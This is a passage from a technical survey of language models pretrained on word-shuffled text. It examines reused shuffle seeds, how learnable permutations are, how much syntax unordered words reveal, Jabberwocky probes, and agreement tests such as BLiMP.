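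To isolate this effect, the researchers built two corpora from randomly drawn tokens, so that no original word order could survive. For one, they shuffled the tokens of 100,000 sentences across the whole corpus but kept the original sentence lengths. This broke the link between sentence length and vocabulary, and the position embeddings of a model trained on this corpus showed no correlations.

For the other corpus, they created an artificial link between sentence length and vocabulary. They split the vocabulary into two halves of 2,500 subwords with roughly equal total frequency, and chose a cut-off length that divided the corpus's tokens equally between shorter and longer sentences. Shorter sentences drew 80% of their tokens from one half of the vocabulary and 20% from the other, and longer sentences did the reverse. This time, the position embeddings were correlated.

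The experiment shows that a link between sentence length and vocabulary can produce the pattern, but not how strong the effect is in real text, where most common words appear in sentences of every length. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) nevertheless presents this link as the way masked models learn informative position embeddings from text shuffled after segmentation.

Sentence length also gives a model no evidence about English word order, such as whether subjects come before verbs. The leak could still raise a probe's score. If nearby positions have similar embeddings, the probe can more easily learn from the treebank that a word's head is usually close by.

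The frequency-only corpus of Sinha and colleagues does not preserve the link between sentence length and vocabulary. Researchers who compare a model with one trained on that corpus may therefore attribute to word co-occurrence an advantage that comes from sentence length. One way to address this is to train another control model on text in which tokens are swapped only among sentences of the same length. This keeps the link between length and vocabulary but removes the co-occurrence of words within sentences.

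### Reused random seeds

Sinha and colleagues themselves raised another possible problem. Their program used the same random seed for every sentence so that others could reproduce the corpus. It therefore shuffled all sentences with the same number of words in the same way. If "they clean his messy bookshelf" becomes "clean bookshelf messy they his", then "we saw her new car" becomes "saw car new we her". In both, the verb comes first and its subject fourth. A model that learned the permutation for each sentence length could recover all of English grammar.

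To test this, they trained a second word-shuffled model with varied seeds, then fine-tuned both models on eight tasks and compared their scores. The scores differed by less than half a point on six of the tasks. The exceptions were CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, and PAWS, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning.

| Task | Same seed | Varied seeds | Natural-order model |
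|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 31.07 | 50.14 | 52.45 |
| PAWS (accuracy) | 89.69% | 91.99% | 94.49% |

If reusing seeds had helped the model recover word order, it should have done better than the model with varied seeds. Instead, it did worse on both CoLA and PAWS, which depend on word order more than most tasks. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the CoLA gap may come from different starting weights, and CoLA scores vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the same-seed model. The PAWS gap is harder to explain this way, because the standard deviation there is only 0.6 points. Perhaps a model trained with a fixed permutation learns consistent but wrong patterns of word position, which fine-tuning then has to undo.

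Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they say the comparison proves that reconstructing the natural order is difficult even with a single seed. They did not run the syntactic probes on the model with varied seeds, and fine-tuning on ordinary sentences can teach a model word order that it did not learn in pretraining.

It is also unclear how much the seeds varied. According to the text, each sentence had a different seed, but according to the table caption, each shard did, and a shard was a fifth of the corpus. If the caption is right, the second corpus still had only about five permutations for each sentence length, so we can learn little from the comparison about fresh permutations.

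### How learnable a fixed permutation is

Kallini and colleagues compared fixed and fresh permutations directly. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on versions of a 100-million-word English corpus, with five runs for each version. In one version, every sentence received its own random permutation. In three others, sentences with the same number of tokens received the same permutation, and each version used a different set of permutations. They did all the shuffling after segmentation.

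Perplexity was highest for fresh permutations, lower for the three fixed versions, and lowest for ordinary English. *Anything Goes?* reproduced the study's ranking of shuffled languages with a tenth of the text. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), which disputes the wider conclusions of this research, also notes that random shuffles were the hardest to learn.

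The ranking alone does not prove that the models learned the fixed permutations. A fresh permutation of $n$ different words adds up to $\log_2(n!)$ bits of randomness that no model can predict, which is 61 bits for a twenty-word sentence, or about three bits per word. Martins and colleagues explain that a fixed permutation adds almost nothing, because one rule covers every sentence of the same length. Fresh permutations might therefore be harder to predict even if the models had learned nothing about the fixed ones.

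Kallini and colleagues also ran a more convincing test. They took each model trained on a fixed version of the shuffle and evaluated it on text from the other versions. Every model had lower perplexity on its own version, even though the texts were equally random, so the models had learned at least something about their own permutations.

However, the models had not learned the fixed permutations well. When the perplexities reported by Jia and colleagues are converted into bits per token, GPT-2's loss was 0.66 bits higher on text shuffled with fixed permutations than on natural text, and 0.88 bits higher with fresh ones. An ideal learner would reduce the first figure almost to zero. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on ordinary text, the figures were 0.23 and 0.48. The larger model came closer to the ideal, so reused seeds may matter more as models grow.

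Martins and colleagues studied fixed permutations more gradually, though without a fresh version for comparison. For each sentence length from 1 to 80 words, they drew one permutation $\pi$ with the probability

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta d(\pi)}}{Z}$$

Here $d$ is the number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\theta$ controls the disorder. At $\theta=1$, an order one swap away from the original is 37% as likely as the original. At $\theta=0$, all orders are equally likely, and large negative values of $\theta$ reverse the sentence.

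Surprisal was highest around $\theta=0$ in all ten languages. Reversed sentences were almost as easy to learn as ordinary ones. Reversal and an irregular fixed permutation both preserve all the information in the original, but the models evidently learned much more easily when the rule kept neighbours together. They had only 50 million parameters and trained for 1,000 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

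Some evidence suggests that probes are insensitive to reversal too. Kallini and colleagues trained probes to classify phrases by type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, from their averaged token vectors. The probe results differed very little between models trained on ordinary text and those trained on reversed text. The researchers did not run this probe on the shuffled versions, in which phrases no longer form continuous stretches of text.

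Most of this evidence comes from left-to-right models, which cannot determine a sentence's length until it ends. A masked model such as RoBERTa receives the whole sentence at once, so it might learn length-based permutations more easily. The GPT-2 experiments may therefore understate how much reused seeds could have helped Sinha and colleagues' word-shuffled model.

### A checklist for a clean scramble

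- Lowercase the text and remove punctuation before shuffling, as Martins and colleagues did.
- Give every sentence its own permutation, drawn from all possible orders, and draw a new one on each pass through the corpus if possible.
- Set the random seed once, at the start of the program. This makes the corpus reproducible without repeating permutations.
- Use one token per word, or train one model with shuffling before segmentation and another with shuffling after it.
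- Count original and reversed word pairs at each sentence length, and look for any imbalance.
- Train a control model on text whose tokens have changed places between sentences of equal length.
- Examine the correlations between position embeddings in every model, and run the order probes on the frequency-only model as well as the shuffled one.

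## Measuring how much syntax the words alone reveal

Even a perfectly scrambled corpus contains all the words of each sentence, and those words can reveal a lot of its grammar. For example, *chef*, *onion* and *chopped* suggest who chopped what, in any order. Researchers have measured how often the words are enough, which depends on language as much as on models, using both human readers and software.

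### Guessing the subject and the object

In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took clauses from parsed corpora and reduced each to its verb and the main nouns of its subject and object, removing endings that would show case or agreement. Participants saw the verb followed by the two nouns in random order and chose the noun that did the action. For *chewed bone dog*, the right answer is *dog*.

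Average accuracy ranged from 88.0% to 89.7% across four English versions of the experiment and was 86.7% in a Russian version, compared with 50% for guessing. The words alone, without their order or endings, were about equally informative in both languages.

Accuracy depended heavily on which of the nouns were animate. The table shows the English clauses, from easiest to hardest.

| Subject | Object | Example | Clauses |
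|---|---|---|---|
| animate | inanimate | guys cooked food | 436 |
| inanimate | inanimate | alternatives do not have requirements | 518 |
| animate | animate | Petrarch meets Laura | 88 |
| inanimate | animate | shops have owners | 48 |

The two hardest types make up only an eighth of the clauses, so a test set drawn from ordinary text will contain few sentences in which the roles depend on word order.

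Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10–15% of sentences. That may be too low for these clauses, because it counts lucky guesses as evidence that the words were enough. If people knew the answer in 78% of cases and tossed a coin in the other 22%, they would also score 89%. The results for individual clauses suggest a figure in between. About 70% of the English clauses had an accuracy above 90%, while only 5% had an accuracy below one half, which suggests that the words in those few clauses were misleading.

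The participants also had less information than a normal reader, who sees the rest of the sentence and the text before it. The experiment left out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the original English sample. Many pronouns reveal their role by their form, as *they* and *them* do. When they include such clauses, the researchers estimate that word order is redundant about 95% of the time in English and 98% in Russian with its case endings intact. These figures apply only to subjects and objects of transitive verbs. Working out every link in a long sentence from its unordered words would be much harder.

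To cover more languages, Mahowald and colleagues trained small neural networks to do the same task from static word vectors, using 42 treebanks in 30 languages. The median accuracy was 87%, and the range was from 65% for a Chinese treebank to 99% for Hungarian. The low Chinese result may reflect poor word vectors for that language. Here the words kept their endings, which gave the networks an extra clue in languages with case marking. The networks averaged 89% in those languages and 82% in the others.

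These networks are in effect probes of a representation that contains no sentence. A probe that identifies subjects and objects in ordinary text should therefore have to beat about 87%, not 50%. Papadimitriou and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the two nouns, so that the words support the wrong answer.

UAS and UUAS do not depend on these roles. To score well on either metric, a probe must identify which words in a sentence belong together.

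### Putting shuffled words back in order

If someone could restore the original order of a shuffled sentence, they could parse it normally. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) tested how often this is possible, using GPT-2 to judge which order is most probable. Even a ten-word sentence has over 3.6 million orders, so they developed a search that examines only a small fraction of them:

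1. Start with the words in a random order.
2. Consider ways of cutting the sentence into a few pieces and rearranging the pieces. Use GPT-2's predictions for the current order to estimate which rearrangements would place likely words after one another.
3. Have GPT-2 calculate the actual probability of 128 promising candidates.
4. Keep the best candidate if it is more probable than the current order, and repeat until 128 rounds in a row bring no improvement.

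Moving whole pieces lets the search keep a good phrase intact while finding a better place for it. A search that builds the sentence from left to right cannot do this and often ends up with leftover words that fit nowhere.

The researchers compared the results with the original sentences using BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On 2,416 sentences from the Penn Treebank, the smallest standard version of GPT-2 scored 50.0 and the best of the larger versions 54.6. The sentences found with the smaller model were on average slightly more probable than the originals according to that model. GPT-2 often gave a different word order a higher probability than the writer's, so a better search would not have helped much.

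Length made a large difference. These are the BLEU scores for sentences without punctuation:

| Words in sentence | Yelp reviews | Wikipedia | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| 10–19 | 69.5 | 67.4 | 51.6 |
| 20–29 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| 30–39 | 35.7 | 38.8 | 27.2 |
| 40–49 | 24.7 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

A different word order does not always change the meaning, so three people also rated how closely 250 of the Wikipedia reconstructions matched the meaning of the originals. The search had restored the original order exactly in 47 of them. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, the raters judged the meaning similar or identical in more than half of their ratings, but that share fell sharply for longer sentences.

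Some of the failures are fluent sentences with a different meaning. One original sentence described an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. In the reconstruction, Marx and Lenin's essay furthered Mao's thesis. Only a reader who knows some history can tell which order is right.

GPT-2 did much better when only part of the text was out of order. Whitammer and colleagues gave it 50-token passages with the last seven tokens shuffled. In 83% of cases, GPT-2 assigned the original order the highest probability of all 5,040 possible orders. But it had 43 tokens of ordered text to help it, and the passages came from a reconstruction of its training data.

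All these results depend on a model that had already learned English from ordinary text. They show how much the words reveal to someone who knows English word order, which a model trained on shuffled text has had no chance to learn. They are more relevant to the test in which a researcher shuffles the input of a model trained on ordinary text. That model could in principle restore the order internally, so a probe might find syntax in its vectors even if that syntax depends entirely on word order.

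BERT seems to reconstruct the order of shuffled words only to a limited extent. Whitammer and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge whether a sentence answers a question, then tested it on shuffled sentences. Its accuracy was 90.7% with the original order and 74.8% with a random one. When the search reordered the shuffled words first, accuracy rose to 86.4%. Most of the information lost in shuffling could therefore be recovered from the words, but BERT had not recovered it by itself.

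In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 models that had not learned normal word order, because Kallini and colleagues had pretrained them on altered English. Mohammadi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100,000 pairs of sentences to turn altered sentences back into the originals. They then tested the models on transcribed speech, with about 12 words per sentence, and on books, with about 47.

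They counted how often the output matched the original exactly, and they also parsed both. Each parse gave a list of dependency triples, each consisting of a word, its head and the relation between them. The F1 score combines the share of the output's triples that appear in the original with the share of the original's triples that appear in the output.

| Alteration | Exact match, speech | Exact match, books | Triple F1, speech | Triple F1, books |
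|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second part of sentence reversed | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Shuffled in groups of three tokens | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Whole sentence shuffled | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

For fully shuffled speech, the model restored fewer than a quarter of the sentences exactly but got about half of the grammatical relations right. Parsing the shuffled words directly gave an F1 of only 0.18. On the longer sentences from books, the model failed almost completely. Its output still had links of about the same average length as natural English, so Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as fluent but unfaithful to the original.

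One result suggests that the models did not use all the information they had. A twelve-token sentence shuffled in groups of three has 1,296 possible orders, while a full shuffle has 479 million. Yet on speech, the models exactly restored more of the fully shuffled sentences than of those shuffled in groups. The scores are therefore better treated as a lower estimate of how much syntax the words reveal. The models must also have learned normal English word order during fine-tuning, since every training pair included a correct sentence.

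### Why the number of hidden words matters

A masked language model only has to predict the hidden words, and how much word order helps depends on how many words are hidden. Without order, the model cannot distinguish one gap from another, which is the problem with the no-position model. Suppose *dog* and *chased* are missing from "the dog chased a cat". Even a reader who knew which two words were missing, but not their order, would have to give each word a probability of one half in each gap, for a loss of one bit per gap. This problem does not arise when only one word is missing.

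In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) measured the effect in an artificial language. Its sentences came from a grammar in which every rule had a fixed probability, so the researchers could estimate the correct probability of each missing word. They did this once for ordered contexts ($p_o$) and once for contexts treated as unordered collections of words ($p_u$). The divergence between the two measures how much the order adds:

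$$D_{KL}(p_o, p_u) = \sum_{x,y} p_o(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_o(y \mid x)}{p_u(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the context and $y$ is the missing word. The divergence was low when one word was missing and grew as the researchers hid more words.

They then trained BERT models on this language with and without position embeddings. With one hidden word, the two versions performed about equally well. With more hidden words, the ordinary model's predictions stayed close to the probabilities for ordered contexts. The no-position model's predictions stayed close to those for unordered contexts, so it was not recovering the order some other way.

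Lasri and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the large gap that Haviv and colleagues found between masked models with and without position embeddings. A left-to-right model predicts only one token at a time, so comparing it with a masked model is unfair unless both have similar numbers of tokens to predict. The survey *Language Model Behavior* notes that small masked models trained on real text do about as well without position embeddings as with them, particularly when few tokens are hidden.

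Trained models can depend on word order even when only one word is missing. In the experiment by Feldman and colleagues, shuffling left XLM-R almost unable to restore a single hidden word. An ideal predictor might need word order very little here, but XLM-R was trained on ordered text and depended on the order. Lasri and colleagues also caution that their artificial language has a fixed word order, and that the results may differ in languages where word order varies.

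### Whether co-occurrence yields dependency trees

The explanation based on co-occurrence assumes that words which often appear together tend to be grammatically linked. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Alleman and colleagues used to control for co-occurrence, makes this testable:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(x;y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose a corpus has a million sentences, of which 1,000 contain *chef* and 2,000 contain *onion*. If the words were unrelated, about two sentences would contain both. If 100 do, the words occur together 50 times as often as expected, and their PMI is $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. For the other pairs in the table, whose counts are also invented, suppose that *chopped* appears in 500 sentences and *the* in 600,000.

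| Pair | Expected together | Found together | PMI | Linked in "the chef chopped an onion"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chopped, onion | 1 | 150 | 7.2 | yes |
| chef, onion | 2 | 100 | 5.6 | no |
| chef, chopped | 0.5 | 10 | 4.3 | yes |
| the, chef | 600 | 900 | 0.6 | yes |

The tree that connects *chef*, *chopped* and *onion* with the highest total pointwise mutual information (PMI) links *chopped* to *onion* and *chef* to *onion*. The first link correctly joins the verb to its object, but the second wrongly attaches the subject to the object. *Chef* and *onion* belong to the same topic, and PMI cannot distinguish that from a grammatical relation. *The* and *chef* are certainly linked grammatically, but their PMI is low because *the* occurs with almost everything.

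Linked words do have high PMI on average, which is the main finding of Futrell, Qian and colleagues in *Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information*. They calculated mutual information, the average PMI over many pairs, for the links in 320 million tokens of automatically parsed English web text. It was higher for linked pairs than for unlinked pairs separated by the same distance and in the same direction.

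Even this much text was too little to estimate mutual information reliably for individual words. When the researchers re-paired heads and dependents at random, mutual information should have been zero, but the estimate was 0.47 bits. They therefore repeated the analysis with parts of speech and with 300 clusters of similar words, for which the estimates had stabilized. Linked pairs still had higher mutual information than unlinked pairs at every distance up to seven intervening words.

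Futrell and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that a grammar predicts each word $w_i$ only from its head $h_i$. The probability it gives to a sentence is the product of the terms $p(w_i \mid h_i)$. By the definition of PMI, each term can be rewritten as

$$\log_2 p(w_i \mid h_i) = \log_2 p(w_i) + \mathrm{pmi}(w_i; h_i)$$

The first term on the right is the same whichever word is the head, so the tree that predicts the words best is the one with the highest total PMI. Futrell and colleagues propose that linguists choose the trees that best explain which words can occur in a sentence. If so, those trees should have high mutual information between heads and dependents.

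A high average does not mean that PMI can pick out the links in a particular sentence. In *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) built the trees with the highest total PMI and compared them with the annotated trees for 1,700 sentences of the Penn Treebank. For one version, they estimated PMI from word2vec vectors. For the others, they used language models to calculate a contextual version, which measures how much one word helps to predict another given the rest of the sentence:

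$$\mathrm{CPMI}(w_i; w_j) = \log \frac{p(w_i \mid W_{-i})}{p(w_i \mid W_{-i,j})}$$

In the numerator, the model predicts $w_i$ from all the other words in the sentence. In the denominator, it predicts $w_i$ with $w_j$ hidden as well. If hiding *onion* makes *chopped* much harder to predict, the pair gets a high score.

The table shows the share of annotated links that each method recovered. The first column of figures is the overall UUAS.

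| Method | All links | Links between adjacent words | Longer links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 22% | 34% | 10% |
| Each word joined to the next | 49% | 100% | 0% |
| Word2vec | 39% | 59% | 19% |
| BERT-large | 47% | 81% | 13% |
| DistilBERT | 48% | 72% | 24% |
| XLNet-base | 45% | 66% | 25% |

None of the language models that Hoover and colleagues tried did better than joining neighbouring words. BERT-large came close mainly because its trees also consist largely of links between neighbours. On longer links it was barely better than chance. Direct objects were among the few relations for which the models beat both baselines, as one might expect from *chopped* and *onion*. Multilingual BERT gave similar results in other languages, from 40% in Chinese to 52% in Polish among those the paper highlights.

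The random score of 22% is higher than the 9.5% calculated earlier for random trees because the trees here cannot contain crossing links. Under this rule, many neighbouring words must be linked, and applying it requires the original word order. Word2vec also learns from words that appear close to each other. Its score of 39% is therefore not a pure measure of what unordered sentences reveal, though the researchers report similar results without the rule.

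Hoover and colleagues also calculated CPMI for parts of speech instead of words, to test the objection that individual words carry so much information about topics that it obscures the grammar. The trees were no better, with a UUAS between 32% and 48%.

The two studies are compatible. A twenty-word sentence has 19 links and 171 unlinked pairs, so linked pairs can have a higher average PMI even when many unlinked pairs in the same sentence, such as *chef* and *onion*, have a higher PMI than some of the links.

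Co-occurrence alone therefore seems unable to explain the parsing probe's score of 79.4% on the word-shuffled model. Trees based on word2vec recover about half as many links, even though UUAS is the more lenient measure. Much of the difference probably comes from what the probe learns from the treebank, which would also fit the high score of the frequency-only model. However, Hoover and colleagues tested only simple ways of turning statistics into trees, and a supervised probe may make better use of the same information.

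### Keeping the order and removing the meanings

The reverse test leaves the grammar intact and removes the clues that familiar words provide. Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" shows that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell went further and replaced many of the words with invented ones, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky".

Their pseudowords came from a database of one-syllable strings that look like English but have no meaning. They took a subset that people had judged plausible and added regular English endings by rule, which gave them 1,361 pseudowords in 2,377 forms. They then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank wherever they had a pseudoword of the same grammatical type. "The old dog chased a small cat" might become "the plone glaff snopped a thrin blick".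 Articles, prepositions and most other function words stayed the same, as did the correct tree for each sentence.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes, the structural probe and one they call the perceptron probe, on normal sentences and tested them on both versions. The perceptron probe uses the same kind of transformation as the structural probe to calculate distances between words, but it is trained to make the minimum spanning tree match the annotated tree, without requiring each distance to equal a number of links. They scored the perceptron probe by UUAS and the structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances, which is 1 when the probe puts all the distances in the right order.

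They applied both probes to the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and every score fell on the Jabberwocky sentences. UUAS dropped by an average of 15.4 points with the perceptron probe. The probes had evidently relied partly on familiar words, but these did not explain all of their success, since BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined static word vectors with position embeddings.

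The structural probe gave less favourable results. One baseline ignores the words and predicts, for each sentence length, the tree made of the most common links between positions in the training data. BERT's correlation was 0.078 higher than this baseline's on normal sentences, but only 0.037 higher on Jabberwocky sentences. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by joining each word to the next. How much syntax BERT appears to know depends a lot on the choice of probe and measure.

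Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were not trained on Jabberwocky sentences, so they may have learned to use clues from meaning simply because those clues were available. A fairer test would train them on Jabberwocky sentences too, but the researchers did not have enough pseudowords for this. Testing a probe on shuffled sentences after training it on natural ones has the same problem.

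The language models had not seen such sentences either. Their tokenizers probably split many pseudowords into unusual fragments, and the resulting vectors may be poor for reasons unrelated to syntax. Pseudowords also remove some grammatical information as well as meaning. An English speaker knows that *chased* normally takes an object and *slept* does not, but cannot know whether *snopped* does. Part of the 15.4-point drop may therefore come from losing grammatical information about individual words.

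*Language Model Behavior* summarises studies in which people, too, made more subject-verb agreement errors in meaningless sentences than in meaningful ones when the subject was far from its verb, though the effect was smaller than in language models. A model could therefore know the grammar and still do worse on nonsense sentences.

Other research on nonsensical sentences supports a mixed conclusion. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) examines phrase structure rather than dependency links in BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT. Linear probes still found the structure in nonsensical sentences, and the four models performed about equally well overall.

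*Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) uses priming, the tendency to expect a sentence structure again after meeting it once, so it needs no trained probe. Some of the effect remained with implausible sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", but it differed between structures. The researchers concluded that the models' encoding of structure depended partly on whether a sentence was plausible.

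Separating grammar from plausibility is also difficult when a probe is trained on altered sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that learns to distinguish ordinary sentences from ones altered by inserting, deleting or locally shuffling words. All the altered sentences are labeled ungrammatical in the training data, but the researchers point out that some may only be implausible. The probe could then succeed by detecting strange combinations of words instead of grammatical errors.

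Jabberwocky sentences would be a particularly informative test of models pretrained on scrambled text. If the word-shuffled model's lead over the frequency-only model in labelling parts of speech comes from co-occurrence, the lead should shrink when pseudowords replace most of the content words, because neither model saw the pseudowords in pretraining. The natural-order model should keep more of its lead, since it has learned that the word after *the* is often a noun, whatever its spelling. Training the probe on Jabberwocky sentences, as well as testing it on them, would prevent it from relying on familiar words. A researcher could get enough pseudowords by allowing more than one syllable, and could run the comparison on existing models.

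## Comparing probe scores with the model's own predictions and task results

A syntactic probe learns from thousands of parsed sentences, so its score always reflects some knowledge that did not come from the language model. Researchers can avoid this by testing the model's own predictions, which requires no further training. They can also fine-tune the whole model for a practical task, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Models pretrained on scrambled text do badly on many predictions that depend on grammar but do well on most practical tasks.

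### A minimal-pair test of agreement

A minimal-pair test compares two sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. This pair comes from BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English pairs:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

The verb has to agree with the plural noun *prints*. A model that matches verbs to the nearest noun will predict *aggravates*, because *vase* is singular. Word co-occurrence is also little help, since the sentence contains both singular and plural nouns, and prints and vases are equally plausible as things that aggravate someone.

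With a masked model, the researcher hides the verb and compares the probabilities the model assigns to its two forms. If the correct form, *aggravate*, gets 3% and *aggravates* gets 1%, the model passes, even though the other 96% goes to different words. The score is the share of pairs the model passes, and guessing would produce 50%. A left-to-right model predicts the verb from only the words before it, so researchers usually compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences instead.

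### How shuffled models handle agreement

Sinha and colleagues ran this test on three sets of sentences. Linzen and colleagues had taken the first from Wikipedia, choosing sentences with at least one noun between the subject and the verb. Gulordava and colleagues made the second by replacing words with random ones of the same part of speech and inflection, so that meaning would offer fewer clues. Marvin and Linzen built the third to cover particular grammatical patterns.

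| Pretraining text | Linzen | Gulordava | Marvin and Linzen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 91.17% | 68.66% | 88.05% |
| Runs of four shuffled | 66.93% | 69.47% | 70.66% |
| Runs of three shuffled | 64.60% | 66.10% | 73.82% |
| Runs of two shuffled | 61.27% | 60.20% | 73.95% |
| Single words shuffled | 58.96% | 68.10% | 70.69% |
| Frequency-only | 65.36% | 60.88% | 50.10% |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the natural-order model scores 24 points higher than the model trained on shuffled runs of four words. The parser-like probe put the same two models only 1.4 points apart on the Penn Treebank. In a minimal-pair test, the model has no treebank to learn from, and runs of four words are often too short to connect a verb to a distant subject. Part of the 24-point gap may also arise because ordinary sentences are slightly unfamiliar to models trained on shuffled runs.

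The results for separate constructions show when the words alone are enough. The examples in the table are invented.

| Construction | Natural order | Runs of four | Runs of two | Single words | Frequency-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef smiles | 95.3% | 88.8% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 50.0% |
| The chef near the dogs smiles | 89.9% | 60.6% | 53.6% | 70.3% | 50.0% |
| The chef that the dogs like smiles | 90.0% | 61.3% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 50.0% |

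The first construction has only one noun, so a model can choose the verb by checking whether that noun is singular or plural. The word-shuffled model does this fairly well. In the second construction, where another noun comes between the subject and the verb, it beats both models trained on shuffled runs. A plausible reason is that the noun just before a verb was often its subject in those two models' training text, so they learned to match neighbouring words. That rule gives a score of 50% if the intervening noun differs in number from the subject in half the sentences, so a model can lose accuracy by learning a little word order.

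### Misleading agreement scores

The frequency-only model scored 65.36% on the Wikipedia sentences, higher than the word-shuffled model, even though it had learned nothing about word order or co-occurrence. Sinha and colleagues found that most of the correct verbs in this set were singular, and weak models tended to prefer singular verbs whatever the sentence, which raised their scores. To correct for this, they repeated sentences until singular and plural answers were equally common.

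| Nouns between subject and verb | Singular / plural sentences | Frequency-only, original | Frequency-only, rebalanced | Word-shuffled, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,011 / 10,112 | 62.6% | 58.9% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 3,120 / 1,312 | 71.2% | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 733 / 215 | 74.1% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| 4 | 206 / 51 | 80.0% | 76.3% | 62.3% |

The original and rebalanced scores imply that the frequency-only model was right on about 82% of singular sentences in every group. Its accuracy on plural sentences was 36% in the first group and about 70% in the last, which has only 51 plural sentences. Rebalancing repeated each of those 51 sentences about six times, which does not make the 70% figure more reliable.

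The overall scores are close to unweighted averages of the four groups, so the 257 sentences in the last group count about as much as the 24,123 in the first. This explains the frequency-only model's apparent lead. In the first group, which contains four-fifths of the sentences, the frequency-only model scores about a point lower than the word-shuffled model.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the remaining inconsistencies to tiny probabilities. In the first group, the natural-order model gave the correct verb a probability that was on average 25 percentage points higher than the incorrect verb's. The difference was 4 points for the model trained on runs of four words, 0.08 for the word-shuffled model and almost zero for the frequency-only model. So a score of 60% can depend on differences of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

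Small differences in probability can still be meaningful. If a model assigns 0.02% to one form and 0.01% to the other, the first is twice as likely, although the difference is only 0.01 percentage points. The average logarithm of the ratio between the correct and incorrect forms' probabilities would show how strongly a model favors the correct form, even when both probabilities are low.

The Gulordava results are too noisy to rank the models. The published spread is 11.6 points for the natural-order model and 24.3 for the frequency-only model, mostly because scores differ widely between groups of sentences. In the group with two intervening nouns, the frequency-only model scored 88.9% and the natural-order model 55.6%. Every average score in that group is a multiple of 1/27, as one would expect from three runs on only nine sentences. The group still counts for about a third of the overall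 score.

On sentences without an intervening noun, the models rank as expected, with the natural-order model at 79.4%, the word-shuffled model at 53.7% and the frequency-only model at 47.8%. Reporting the groups separately, with the number of different sentences in each, would have avoided most of the confusion.

### Whether probe scores predict grammatical performance

Probes and minimal pairs also disagree for models trained on ordinary text. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether higher probe scores go with better BLiMP performance in 32 such models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3, RoBERTa and T5.

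They trained three syntactic probes on the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and stretches the model's vectors, and one that predicts each word's head. Before training, they subtracted each word's context-free embedding from its vector so that the probes would rely less on word identity. They then applied the best version of each probe to the grammatical BLiMP sentences and compared the probe's score with the model's minimal-pair accuracy.

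For the structural probe, models with a UUAS 10 points higher tended to have BLiMP scores only 1.3 points higher. Differences in UUAS explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant ($p=0.117$). The head-predicting probe's scores showed no relationship with BLiMP scores ($p=0.998$).

Only one of BLiMP's 13 groups of grammatical phenomena, anaphor agreement (as in "Many girls insulted themselves"), showed a significant relationship with any syntactic probe. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict distances between static word vectors, a task that requires no syntax, and that probe's score predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. An isolated correlation is therefore weak evidence that a syntactic probe has found what the model uses.

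They also examined individual sentences. In the example about Nina, the probe should link *prints* to *aggravate*, since a model needs that link to choose the right verb. On three of four difficult sets of pairs, for most models, the probe's search for the relevant link and the model's choice on the pair both succeeded or both failed only 40–60% of the time. If the two were unrelated and each succeeded half the time, they would match in 50% of cases.

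One problem with the study is that its models differ in size, architecture and training data, which could hide a relationship that exists among otherwise similar models. A second problem is that their head-probe scores were close together, leaving little variation to use for prediction. The models of Sinha and colleagues avoid the first problem because they share an architecture and a training schedule, and the probe also missed a large difference in agreement there.

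Agarwal and colleagues conclude that targeted tests such as BLiMP remain the "gold standard". Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), who review 337 studies in *The Grammar of Transformers*, note that these tests cover only what fits into pairs of similar sentences. In the BLiMP results they collected, the median model scored above 85% on every kind of agreement but below 75% on several other phenomena, including quantifiers and what a pronoun can refer to. Agreement therefore suits comparisons with shuffled models, because ordinary models score high enough on it for a drop to show.

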